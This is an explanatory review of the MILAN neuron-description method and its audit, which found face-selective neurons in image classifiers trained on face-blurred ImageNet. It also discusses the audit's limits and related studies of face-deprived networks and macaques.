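# Face-selective neurons in image classifiers trained on face-blurred ImageNet: the MILAN audit

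## How does MILAN describe a neuron in words?

Image classifiers can develop neurons that respond to human faces even when the faces in their training photographs are blurred. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) reports 142 such neurons in classifiers trained on a face-blurred copy of the ImageNet photo collection, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the original.

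MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) generates a short English phrase describing what a neuron in a vision network responds to, such as "dog noses" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". A single network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many to inspect by eye, so the researchers began their count of face neurons by searching these phrases.

### Neurons and lists of concepts

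An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed set. Many classifiers use labels from ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ImageNet's yearly contest, which began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions.

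Most of the classifiers here are convolutional. Each layer of such a network has many filters, and each filter applies the same small calculation at every position in the image. This produces a map of numbers that are high wherever the image contains the pattern the filter picks out. One filter and its map make up one channel of the layer. Researchers in this field call a channel a "neuron" or "unit", and *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), a later labelling method, uses the terms the same way. The numbers in the map are the neuron's activations.

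Single neurons need not mean anything, because a network could spread every concept across hundreds of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* on the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier. They applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons in the layer and loses no information. The number of distinct human concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80 per cent. The original neurons therefore matched more recognisable concepts than arbitrary mixtures did, which gives some reason to label neurons one at a time.

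The same work introduced the labelling method known as NetDissect. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of many concepts (objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours) appears. NetDissect runs these images through the network and keeps only the strongest 0.5 per cent of a neuron's activations. It enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image, which gives a mask of where the neuron fired, and compares that mask with the marked area for every concept. It scores each match by intersection over union, which is the area the mask and concept share divided by the total area they cover. The best-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label if its score is above 0.04, a lenient threshold. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted NetDissect's label for 71 per cent of the neurons that people could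 interpret, compared with 37 per cent in the first layer.

NetDissect's weak point is its list of concepts, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron matching an understandable concept would score badly if Broden lacked that concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to express more concepts by joining Broden's entries with AND, OR and NOT. NetDissect had labelled one neuron in their scene classifier "bullring". A longer formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, showed that the neuron responded to sports grounds in general, and the overlap score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Another neuron was given the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas recognised it as a detector of vertical rails, but Broden had no label for these, so the formula could only approximate the concept.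 *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search procedure did not guarantee the best formula either.

This is a serious handicap for an audit, because the auditor may be looking for something nobody thought to list. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez said that MILAN's purpose is to let people ask whether a model has learned something they would not have expected.

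### From a neuron to fifteen images

MILAN starts by replacing the neuron with a set of pictures. In principle these are all the image patches *x* on which the neuron's activation *f(x)* exceeds some threshold η:

E = { x : f(x) > η }

That set is too large to handle, so Hernandez and colleagues keep the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly. Each image has a mask marking the region where the neuron's activation exceeds η, which they set at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. These 15 masked images are the neuron's exemplar set, E.

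From here on, MILAN does not use the network under study, so it has no access to the neuron's weights, its weaker responses or its effect on the final classification. Two neurons with the same exemplar set would get the same description even if they responded quite differently to other images. But the method works on almost any vision network, because it only needs a way to find the inputs that excite a neuron most.

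### Choosing the words

Hernandez and colleagues rejected captioning the exemplar set with the description *d* that has the highest p(d|E), the probability that a person shown these regions would describe them as *d*, because people's descriptions are often true but generic. For example, annotators labelled one AlexNet neuron "text", although it responded specifically to text on screens. Hernandez made the same point to MIT News using dogs: a classifier may have many neurons for which "dog" is accurate, so the word doesn't distinguish them.

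MILAN therefore subtracts a second quantity, p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. The difference is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between description and exemplar set:

PMI = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely a description d becomes once the exemplar set E is known. By Bayes' rule, it also equals log p(E|d) − log p(E). Because log p(E) is the same for every description, maximising PMI means choosing the description that makes this set of images most probable. The description "text" fits thousands of exemplar sets, so it makes none of them very probable.

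MILAN estimates each probability with a trained model. The model for p(d|E) adapts the system in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which captions single photographs. That system turns a photograph into a list of feature vectors, one for each location. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory of the words so far, then generates the caption one word at a time, and before each word it recomputes how much weight to give each location. In MILAN, the list instead has one vector for each of the 15 images.

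Hernandez and colleagues make the vectors by passing every image through ResNet101, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and taking features from its first convolutional layer and each of its four later blocks. The early layers represent colour and texture, while the later ones represent objects and scenes. They shrink the neuron's mask to the size of each feature map, multiply the two together and sum the result over all positions, so that features from outside the mask count for little. Some context from outside the mask still affects the vectors, because each feature deep in ResNet101 depends on a wide area of the image around it. ResNet101 stays fixed, and only the part that generates the words is trained on human descriptions. The model for p(d) is simpler, a two-layer LSTM trained only on the text of those descriptions.

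In practice, the pure PMI score produces broken English. Common words such as "the" have a high p(d), so the subtraction penalises any phrase containing them. Wang, Feng and colleagues proposed a two-part correction in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (2020), which addresses the tendency of captioning systems to fall back on stock phrases. They tested a leading captioning model on five very common captions, keeping only those that were wrong for the image. For 73 per cent of images, the model gave at least one of these a higher probability than one of the captions people had written for that image. MILAN adopts both parts of the correction.

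First, a beam search over p(d|E) assembles candidates. It builds descriptions word by word and keeps only the 50 most probable at each step. Then MILAN reranks the 50 survivors by a weighted score:

log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

Suppose, for example, that a neuron's exemplar set consists of dogs' faces, and that two of the candidate descriptions are "animals" and "dog faces".

| Description | Probability given the exemplar set | Probability for any neuron | Weighted score (natural logs) |
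|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.61 + 0.46 = −1.15 |
| "dog faces" | 0.10 | 0.002 | −2.30 + 1.24 = −1.06 |

Plain captioning picks "animals", which is twice as probable as "dog faces" given the images. The weighted score picks "dog faces" by a small margin. With λ = 1, which makes the score pure PMI, the margin would be much larger, with 3.91 for "dog faces" and 0.69 for "animals".

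Setting λ = 0.2 is cautious. A description that is half as probable as its rival, given the images, wins only if it is more than 32 times rarer in general (2^5, since 1/λ = 5). In the example it is 50 times rarer. Wang and colleagues also show that ranking by the weighted score is equivalent to ranking by 0.8 log p(d|E) + 0.2 log p(E|d), which is mostly ordinary captioning with a small bonus for being specific. A phrase that is not among the first 50 cannot win, however specific it is.

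### Sixty thousand human descriptions

Both models need examples of people describing what a set of image regions has in common. Existing caption collections describe whole scenes, one photograph at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues gathered their own and called it MILANNOTATIONS. (Some more recent methods avoid this labour by prompting a ready-made vision–language model, as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does.)

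Hernandez and colleagues took exemplar sets from seven networks, with about 20,000 neurons in total. Four were classifiers, with AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet152 each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, a collection of scenes. Two were versions of BigGAN, which generates images. The seventh was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose 1,200 neurons are single units in fully connected layers rather than convolutional channels. The project page gives the total as 17,000 neurons, but at three descriptions each that would make 51,000 descriptions, and Hernandez and colleagues report nearly 60,000.

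Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the descriptions. Each worker first had to pass a short test by picking the best caption for two sample neurons. They then looked at a neuron's 15 images and summarised everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. They were warned that the regions might show several different things. A description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents, and three people described each neuron. The published examples include "faces of people" and "bottom of human faces", so the descriptions MILAN learned from do mention human faces.

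The three annotators often disagreed. For one AlexNet neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could be fair descriptions of the same pictures, so a model trained on them has no single right answer to learn.

### How closely the descriptions match

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's phrases with people's using BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) devised for judging machine-written text. Older measures count shared words, so when the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", they score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word in the machine's phrase to the most similar word in the human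 phrase and averages the similarities to get precision (P). It then does the same from the human phrase to the machine's to get recall (R). The final score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

An identical phrase scores 1. Unrelated sentences tend to have raw scores well above 0, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version in which such pairs average about 0. Hernandez and colleagues do not say which version they used, though results as low as .01 suggest it was the rescaled one.

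In the main test, the researchers held out one network, trained MILAN on the others, and had it describe the held-out network's neurons. They also ran the two list-based methods and plain captioning, which uses p(d|E) alone, on the same neurons.

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | NetDissect | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
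| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

MILAN comes first in every row, but much of its lead over NetDissect comes from the captioning model; the reranking adds between .01 and .08. The comparison also favours methods whose output resembles human writing. NetDissect can output only a single label, and Compositional Explanations produces formulas of ORs and NOTs, which bear little resemblance to English phrases whatever their merits. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Compositional Explanations to its smaller vocabulary and complicated formulas.

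The held-out networks still resembled some of the networks in MILAN's training data. When MILAN was tested on AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, its training data included AlexNet trained on Places365. Scores were lower when the training and test networks differed more. A version of MILAN trained only on AlexNet neurons scored .28 on ResNet152, and one trained only on ResNet152 neurons scored .35 on AlexNet. Training on ImageNet networks and testing on Places365 networks gave .30. Training on BigGAN and testing on the classifiers gave .27, the lowest of the transfer results. Scores in this range are probably a better estimate of how MILAN would perform on a network unlike any of the seven.

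Agreement among the human annotators, on the same measure, was only .17 to .27. MILAN's descriptions thus matched the annotators' descriptions more closely than those matched one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions will tend to use wording that many annotators share. MILAN's output is consistent with this. In the transfer tests, its phrases averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators, and used about 1,000 different words, against their 4,600. Because the annotators agreed so little, there was no firm standard of correctness, and a score of .35 cannot be read as "35 per cent correct".

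Hernandez and colleagues call this exercise a sanity check on the trained models and say it is not direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable interpretation tool. It could hardly provide such evidence, since the annotators worked from the same 15 images as MILAN. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions against neurons' responses to a full set of images, and MILAN came last of eight single-concept methods.

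Hernandez and colleagues publish examples of MILAN's mistakes. Some descriptions name the wrong thing, such as "noodle dishes" for an AlexNet neuron whose images included brass instruments. Others are too vague, such as "similar color patterns" where a person wrote "sea life". In another case, the highlighted regions showed the crowd at a sports event but MILAN described the athletes, possibly because context outside the mask affected the description. MILAN can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. Its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

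In one randomly chosen example, an annotator described a neuron in the Places365 AlexNet as responding to "heads and balloons", while MILAN described it as "faces of things". A search of MILAN's descriptions for the word "face" would have returned this neuron, even though the annotator's description also mentioned balloons.

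## What did the audit of face-blurred models find?

Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether hiding the faces in a classifier's training photographs stops it from learning about faces. They could use existing classifiers because Yang, Yau and colleagues had blurred the faces in ImageNet for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022) and released classifiers trained on the blurred images.

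### Blurring ImageNet's faces

Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people appear in many of its photographs, sitting on chairs, walking dogs or drinking beer. Many of these people may not know they are in a public dataset. Yang and colleagues wanted to protect their privacy and to find out how much accuracy researchers would lose by using images with blurred faces.

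Yang and colleagues first ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, on all 1,431,093 images. It often mistook animals' faces for human ones. In 20 categories they picked as likely to confuse it, the detector drew an average of 5.5 wrong boxes per 50 images. Workers on Mechanical Turk then corrected the boxes so that each covered at least the mouth, nose, eyes, forehead and cheeks. Every batch of 50 images included three with known answers, and a worker who failed two of these checks had to start the batch again. The corrections cut the average in the difficult categories to 1.25 wrong boxes per 50 images, although the workers left some human faces uncovered.

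The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17 per cent of the collection. Faces appear in 97.5 per cent of bridegroom images but only 0.1 per cent of images of the rock beauty, a tropical fish. In 106 categories, more than half the images contain a face.

To blur an image, Yang and colleagues enlarged each face box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal. They then made a mask M, which is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. They applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, to both the image I and the mask M. The blur's radius was a tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the image, so a box with a diagonal of 100 pixels gave a radius of 10. Finally, they combined the sharp and blurred versions:

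I_new = M_blurred · I_blurred + (1 − M_blurred) · I

M_blurred is close to 1 in the middle of a face, where the result is almost entirely the blurred image, and falls to 0 far from any face, where the photograph is unchanged. In between, the two versions mix, so the blur fades out gradually. Some information about the face survives the blurring, which is why Yang and colleagues also made a version with a plain grey patch over each face.

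Yang and colleagues trained 15 network designs on each version of ImageNet, three times each, and tested them on images of the same kind. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by an average of 0.4 percentage points, from about 89 per cent, and the grey patches lowered it by 0.7 points. The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face, such as harmonicas (8.9 points) and masks (8.7 points). They also tested the models trained on blurred images on ordinary photographs, as the audit would do later. These models scored an average of 0.67 points lower than models trained on ordinary photographs.

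They warned that blurring gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because clothing or height can still identify a person. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a model trained on blurred images could still have features that identify particular individuals or pick out demographic groups.

### Counting the face neurons

Hernandez and colleagues compared 12 of the released blurred models with unblurred counterparts from torchvision, a library of pretrained vision models for the PyTorch software. They used MILAN to describe a subset of the convolutional neurons in each blurred model and the neurons at the same positions in its counterpart. Because two networks trained separately do not learn the same thing in the same channel, the audit compares totals rather than individual pairs of neurons.

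The exemplar sets contained only unblurred images, which was essential because the audit tested how models trained on blurred faces respond to clear ones. If the images had been blurred too, a face neuron's exemplar set would have been full of blurred faces, and MILAN might have described the neuron as something else.

Hernandez and colleagues then searched the descriptions for the words "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". Since these words also appear in descriptions of animals and objects, the researchers inspected every matching neuron by hand and counted it as face-selective only if they confirmed that it was selective for human faces.

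The audit found 213 face-selective neurons in the models trained on unblurred images and 142 in those trained on face-blurred images, or one third fewer. This is an average of about 18 per network without blurring and 12 with it.

### Women's faces and Asian faces

The descriptions also helped Hernandez and colleagues find individual neurons worth examining more closely. They published the exemplar sets of two neurons from a blurred model, one that seemed to respond most strongly to female faces and another to Asian faces.

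*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* became more cautious about these neurons between its first two versions. The first, dated 26 January 2022, says that several face neurons "select for specific, protected attributes such as gender and ethnicity". The second, dated 18 April, says only that the neurons "appear to selectively identify" such faces. Hernandez's MIT thesis of February 2022, which has the same title, makes the stronger claim in its abstract, which mentions neurons "sensitive to protected categories like race and gender". Even in the January version, the caption beneath the two neurons is more careful than the main text and describes a preference that is "not exclusive".

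The April wording fits the evidence better. Hernandez and colleagues do not report how many faces in each exemplar set belonged to the preferred group, or that group's share of all the faces in ImageNet, so luck is hard to rule out. If half of ImageNet's faces are women's and none of the 142 neurons prefers women's or men's faces, each exemplar set is like 15 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of getting 11 or more women's faces is then about 6 per cent, so around eight of the 142 neurons would do so by luck. A set of 15 women's faces would be far more convincing, since each neuron has only a one in 32,768 chance of producing one by luck. Luck is also a worse explanation for the neuron that preferred Asian faces if only a small minority of ImageNet's faces are Asian.

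Even if the neuron does respond more strongly to faces from the group, it could be responding to a trait that is common in that group, such as long hair. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the neuron's response to a large set of faces with known attributes.

### How far to trust the numbers

The finding that blurred models have face neurons is fairly well supported. It does not depend on the unblurred models, and it holds if the inspectors were right about even a modest share of the 142 neurons. The size of the drop in face neurons from unblurred to blurred models is much less certain.

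Hernandez and colleagues do not name the 12 models or the layers, or say how many neurons they examined. MILAN's training data included 1,152 neurons from AlexNet and 3,904 from ResNet152, both trained on ImageNet. If they examined between 1,000 and 4,000 neurons in each blurred model, the 142 face neurons were 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of the total. This estimate is only a guess, but it suggests that face neurons were rare in both sets of models.

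They also do not report how many neurons matched the five words before the inspection, or what the inspectors required before accepting one. ImageNet has many animal categories, so the inspectors probably rejected many neurons that respond to animals. But they could have accepted or rejected a neuron whose exemplar set shows nine people and six dogs. It is also unclear whether the inspectors knew which models were trained on blurred faces. Knowing this might have swayed them in borderline cases.

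The search also missed any face neuron that MILAN described in other words, such as "people" or "hair", so both counts are too low, but not necessarily by the same proportion. For example, if neurons in blurred models tend to respond to the whole head and shoulders, MILAN might describe them as "people" more often, and the true drop would be smaller than one third.

A more serious problem is that the torchvision models came from a different training pipeline, so the two sets of models differed in more than blurring. Yang and colleagues report accuracies that show how much this can matter. Each column in the table gives top-5 accuracy, in per cent, on the kind of images the network was trained on.

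| Network | Torchvision, ordinary images | Yang and colleagues, ordinary images | Yang and colleagues, blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 90.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 88.3 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| SqueezeNet | 80.6 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| VGG16 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| ResNet18 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| ResNet50 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 92.4 |

For the first three networks, the accuracy gap between the two pipelines is at least four times the effect of blurring. For VGG16 and ResNet18 there is almost no gap. Two networks can be equally accurate with different numbers of face neurons. Still, some of the fall from 213 to 142 could come from the pipeline, and the audit provides no way to measure how much.

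Better comparison models existed, because Yang and colleagues had trained every design three times on ordinary images with the same settings as the blurred models. Using those networks would have removed the difference in pipeline. The repeated runs would also have shown how much the number of face neurons varies when the same network is retrained on the same photographs, which Hernandez and colleagues did not measure. If every neuron were an independent draw, a gap of 71 would be nearly four standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. But the neurons in a network develop together, so the variation between runs could be greater than this calculation assumes.

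Blurring can also change a network in ways that seem to have little to do with faces. Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs look almost identical, and most of the images in these two categories contain no human face. Yet when Yang and colleagues trained on blurred images, top-1 accuracy (how often the network's first guess is correct) rose by 16.9 points for huskies and fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs. The networks had switched from favouring the Eskimo dog label to favouring the husky label.

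Finally, the count doesn't distinguish between weakly and strongly selective face neurons, because MILAN describes each neuron using only the 15 images that activate it most. ImageNet has more than enough faces to fill that exemplar set, so a neuron with an activation of 10 for faces and 2 for everything else could have the same set as one with 10 for faces and 9 for footballs. The face neurons in the blurred models might therefore be much less selective than those in the unblurred models, and the audit would still count them equally.

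### Do the classifiers use these neurons?

The audit is evidence that models trained on face-blurred images contain face-selective neurons, but not that the models use them. A neuron can respond to faces without affecting the label the classifier chooses, because later layers may give its output little weight or other neurons may supply the same information. The usual way to check for an effect is ablation, which means setting the neuron's output to zero and seeing what changes, but Hernandez and colleagues did not ablate any of the face neurons.

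*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* does report this kind of test for neurons that respond to text. The training set had ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 images each, and half the images had the correct category name written in the top-left corner. The test images had a random, usually wrong, name in the corner. A ResNet18 trained on the images with names learned to rely on the writing and scored 58.8 per cent on the test images, compared with 80.8 per cent for one trained on images without names.

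MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined in this network. Hernandez and colleagues first removed these neurons one at a time and measured the effect on held-out images that resembled the training set. They then deleted them cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had the smallest effect. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading test images had risen by 4.9 points. When they ranked and deleted neurons in the same way but ignored the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point. So the descriptions helped to find neurons that contributed to the network's errors on the misleading images.

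The 4.9-point gain is less than a quarter of the 22 points lost to the misleading text. It also depends on knowing when to stop deleting neurons, which Hernandez and colleagues judged from the misleading test images. An engineer would not have those images in practice. Using only the held-out images, they would have stopped after eight neurons and gained 3.1 points. Either way, the deleted neurons were only a small fraction of the 300 described as responding to text.

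In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues deleted neurons from a ResNet18 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted neurons at random.

Researchers could run a similar test for faces by deleting the face neurons from one copy of each blurred model and the same number of randomly chosen neurons, in the same layers, from another copy. Harmonicas and masks would be good categories to test because blurring hurt accuracy on them so much. If accuracy on clear photographs of these objects fell further without the face neurons than without the random ones, that would be evidence that the classifier uses the face neurons.

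Ablation would not show whether blurred models have features that can identify individuals, which was also part of the audit's original question. A neuron that responds to every face does not help tell one person from another. To test for identifying features, researchers would need several photographs of each of many people, and would check whether the neurons' activations are more alike for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people.

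## Why would a network trained on blurred faces respond to faces?

Hernandez told MIT News that the blurred models "have never seen a human face before", which made it surprising that some of their neurons seemed sensitive to particular demographic groups. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* does not explain where these neurons come from. Hernandez's remark is not quite true. The blurred photographs still contain some clear human faces, hundreds of thousands of blurred ones and many animal faces, and a network could have learned something about faces from any of them.

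### What the blurred photographs still show

Yang and colleagues checked 20 error-prone categories by hand and found 19 human faces that still had no box after the workers' corrections, an average of 0.95 per 50 images. Ten of the categories were mammals picked at random, and the other ten were those with the most detected faces. All 19 missed faces were in categories full of people, including five each in maypole, volleyball and balance beam.

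At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 27,000 unblurred faces, or roughly one for every 21 that Yang and colleagues found. The true number is probably much lower, since most categories are less error-prone. Some of the faces the detector missed were also badly lit or partly hidden. But even a tenth of 27,000 would be about twice the number of photographs in a typical ImageNet category.

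Blurring also leaves part of each face behind. A Gaussian blur removes fine detail and keeps coarse patterns. When the largest face box has a diagonal of 100 pixels, the blur radius is 10. If that radius is the standard deviation of the blur, as in common image software, a pattern of light and dark that repeats every P pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

exp(−2π² · 10² / P²)

The fraction is 58 per cent for P = 60 and 11 per cent for P = 30. The eyes in a face this size are just under 30 pixels apart, so they would almost disappear. Overall skin colour would largely survive, as would the contrast between dark hair and a pale forehead. Smaller faces in the same photograph lose more because they are blurred with the same radius. Hair and skin colour could be enough to make a neuron prefer women's faces or Asian faces, so a model might develop such a preference without any clear faces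 in its training data.

Animal faces mostly stayed visible because the workers removed most of the boxes the detector had drawn on them. On 50 photographs of gorillas, for example, the number of wrong boxes fell from 32 to seven.

### Five possible explanations

Faces that the blurring missed, blurred heads and animal faces could each explain the face neurons. Two other explanations are possible even if the training photographs contained no faces.

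| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faces | The network learns from the human faces that nobody blurred. | The neurons disappear if the training set has no clear human faces. |
| Blurred heads | A blurred oval above a pair of shoulders helps the network recognise a bridegroom or a harmonica, and a clear face is similar enough to activate the same neuron. | The neurons respond to blurred faces as well as clear ones, and disappear if the training set has no people. |
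| Animal and object faces | Neurons that respond to the faces of dogs, gorillas or masks also respond to human faces. | The neurons respond to these other faces too, and fewer of them develop without such images. |
| General features | Neurons that respond to round shapes, or to dark spots on a pale background, happen to suit faces. | Weakly selective neurons develop even without faces of any kind. |
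| Selectivity before training | Some neurons favour faces because of the random weights a network starts with. | Untrained networks already have face neurons. |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Training a network on images without people is an informative test because it removes both the faces that blurring missed and the blurred heads.

### A network trained without human faces

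Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* to find out whether a visual system needs to see faces to develop parts that specialise in them. They ran a face detector on ImageNet, and two people then screened the images. The team removed any image that either person thought contained the face of a human or another primate, or a cartoon, artwork or object with a human-like face. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 images left.

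This left 662,619 training images in 736 categories, about half of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues trained an AlexNet on them and compared it with PyTorch's AlexNet, pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. They tested the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with photographs of faces and of 204 kinds of object. A channel counted as face-selective if its average activation was highest for faces and significantly higher than for the next-highest category.

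They also tested the two networks on faces by replacing each network's final layers with a new classifier and training it on photographs that included faces. One version had to distinguish faces from objects, and the other had to tell 133 people apart. They repeated both tests with ResNet-18.

| Measure | AlexNet, no faces | AlexNet, ordinary | ResNet-18, no faces | ResNet-18, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
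| Face-selective channels | 2 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| Average response to faces, divided by response to the runner-up | 1.29 | 3.63 | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy at categorising faces | 86.5% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 59.8% |

Face-selective channels can develop without any human faces in the training photographs, but they are much less selective than those of an ordinary AlexNet. Xu and colleagues trained five more copies of the face-deprived AlexNet to check that the result was not due to chance. Each had one or two face-selective channels, again less selective than those of the ordinary network.

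The deprived networks were unexpectedly slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that the deprived AlexNet processes faces more like other objects. Its responses to different faces were less alike than the ordinary network's, which makes individuals easier to separate. Faces were harder to separate from objects because its responses to faces and to bowling pins were more alike. This matters for privacy because a network can have features useful for identifying people even if it has never been trained on a face, although the new classifier needed 250 photographs of each person to use them.

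The ordinary AlexNet's most face-selective channels responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, but those of the deprived network showed no significant difference. This suggests that the deprived network's channels respond to shapes that faces share with other objects, not to the particular arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth.

The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the audit. The ordinary AlexNet had about twice as many training images and came from a different source, so faces may not account for the whole gap between the networks. But the finding that the deprived networks have face-selective channels does not depend on that comparison. The results for ResNet-18 support only the findings about accuracy, since Xu and colleagues don't give its channel counts. The researchers also left dogs, cats and other non-primate animals in the training set, so animal faces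 could still explain the channels.

### Do animal faces matter?

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the role of animals. Their first experiment used PyTorch's pretrained networks, which they assumed were trained on face-blurred photographs. Yang and colleagues describe PyTorch's networks as trained on the original images, so the experiment probably involved no face deprivation.

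In the second, more useful experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained five network designs on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs, after removing the images of people. They then trained the same designs with the animal images removed too. In each trained network, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to distinguish faces from objects.

Removing the animals changed accuracy on this task by only about 3 per cent on average. But two of the five networks no longer mistook face-like objects for faces significantly more often than they mistook ordinary objects for faces. In ResNet101, turning faces upside down reduced accuracy by 8.7 points more when the training set included animals. Animal faces may therefore shape how some networks process human faces, but networks can learn to separate faces from objects without them.

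Zhao and colleagues also conclude that removing animals did not change the proportion of units that respond to faces, but their evidence is weak. They report the same chi-squared result for all five networks (χ² = 6.0, p = 0.20). The test always gives this result when it cross-tabulates three different percentages against three others, so it probably doesn't show whether the proportions changed. They also used a looser criterion than Xu and colleagues, counting any unit in the final layer whose activation correlated with correct answers about faces. In the first experiment, 10 to 20 per cent of the units met this criterion.

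### Networks with no training at all

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. Across 100 random networks, the last convolutional layer had an average of 250 face-selective units, with a standard deviation of 63.

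This count of 250 is not comparable with MILAN's 142, because Baek and colleagues count each position in a channel's map as a separate unit. The 256 channels each have a 13-by-13 map, giving 43,264 units, of which 250 is about 0.6 per cent. Units that share a filter can differ in selectivity, and no particular filter produced most of the face-selective ones. An untrained network may therefore have no channel that MILAN would describe as responding to faces.

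Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects. In one comparison, they examined 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns and 107 for flowers. They argue that random networks tend to produce units selective for things with a simple, distinctive layout, such as faces.

They then trained networks on three sets of images and measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other images, divided by the spread of those responses. Selectivity fell both after training on ordinary ImageNet and after training on 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces. The number of face-selective units also fell, from 4,267 in the untrained networks to 3,561 after ordinary ImageNet and 2,452 after the 500 categories. Selectivity rose only when they added a category of face photographs to ImageNet, so that the network had to learn "face" as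 a label.

This is hard to reconcile with the highly selective channels that Xu and colleagues found in an AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet. The results may differ partly because one study measured whole channels and the other measured single positions. If training on ImageNet weakens the selectivity that random weights provide, random weights alone are unlikely to explain the audit's neurons. Running MILAN on untrained copies of the 12 audited networks would test this directly.

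### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment on animals in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They raised three macaques by hand while hiding all faces from them. The staff wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The macaques saw faces only in test images, and not until they were at least 90 days old.

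Macaques normally develop face domains, patches of the brain that respond more to faces than to objects, by about 200 days of age. In brain scans, the three deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no face-selective responses, although they had clear domains for hands, bodies and scenes. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that the monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after later exposure to faces.

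These results don't necessarily conflict with the face-selective channels in deprived networks, because the monkey scans measure face domains and the network studies measure individual channels. A face domain contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a scan could miss face-selective neurons that are few or scattered. Arcaro and Livingstone note that researchers have found such neurons in macaques aged five and a half weeks, months before face domains appear in scans. The relevant regions in the deprived monkeys also responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects.

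The monkeys' upbringing was also a rough test of the blurred-heads explanation. Every day they saw people whose bodies and hands were visible but whose faces were masked, much like a photograph with a grey patch over the face. This was not enough to give them normal face domains. But there were only three monkeys, and a monkey's brain may not learn from masked people the way a classifier learns from blurred photographs.

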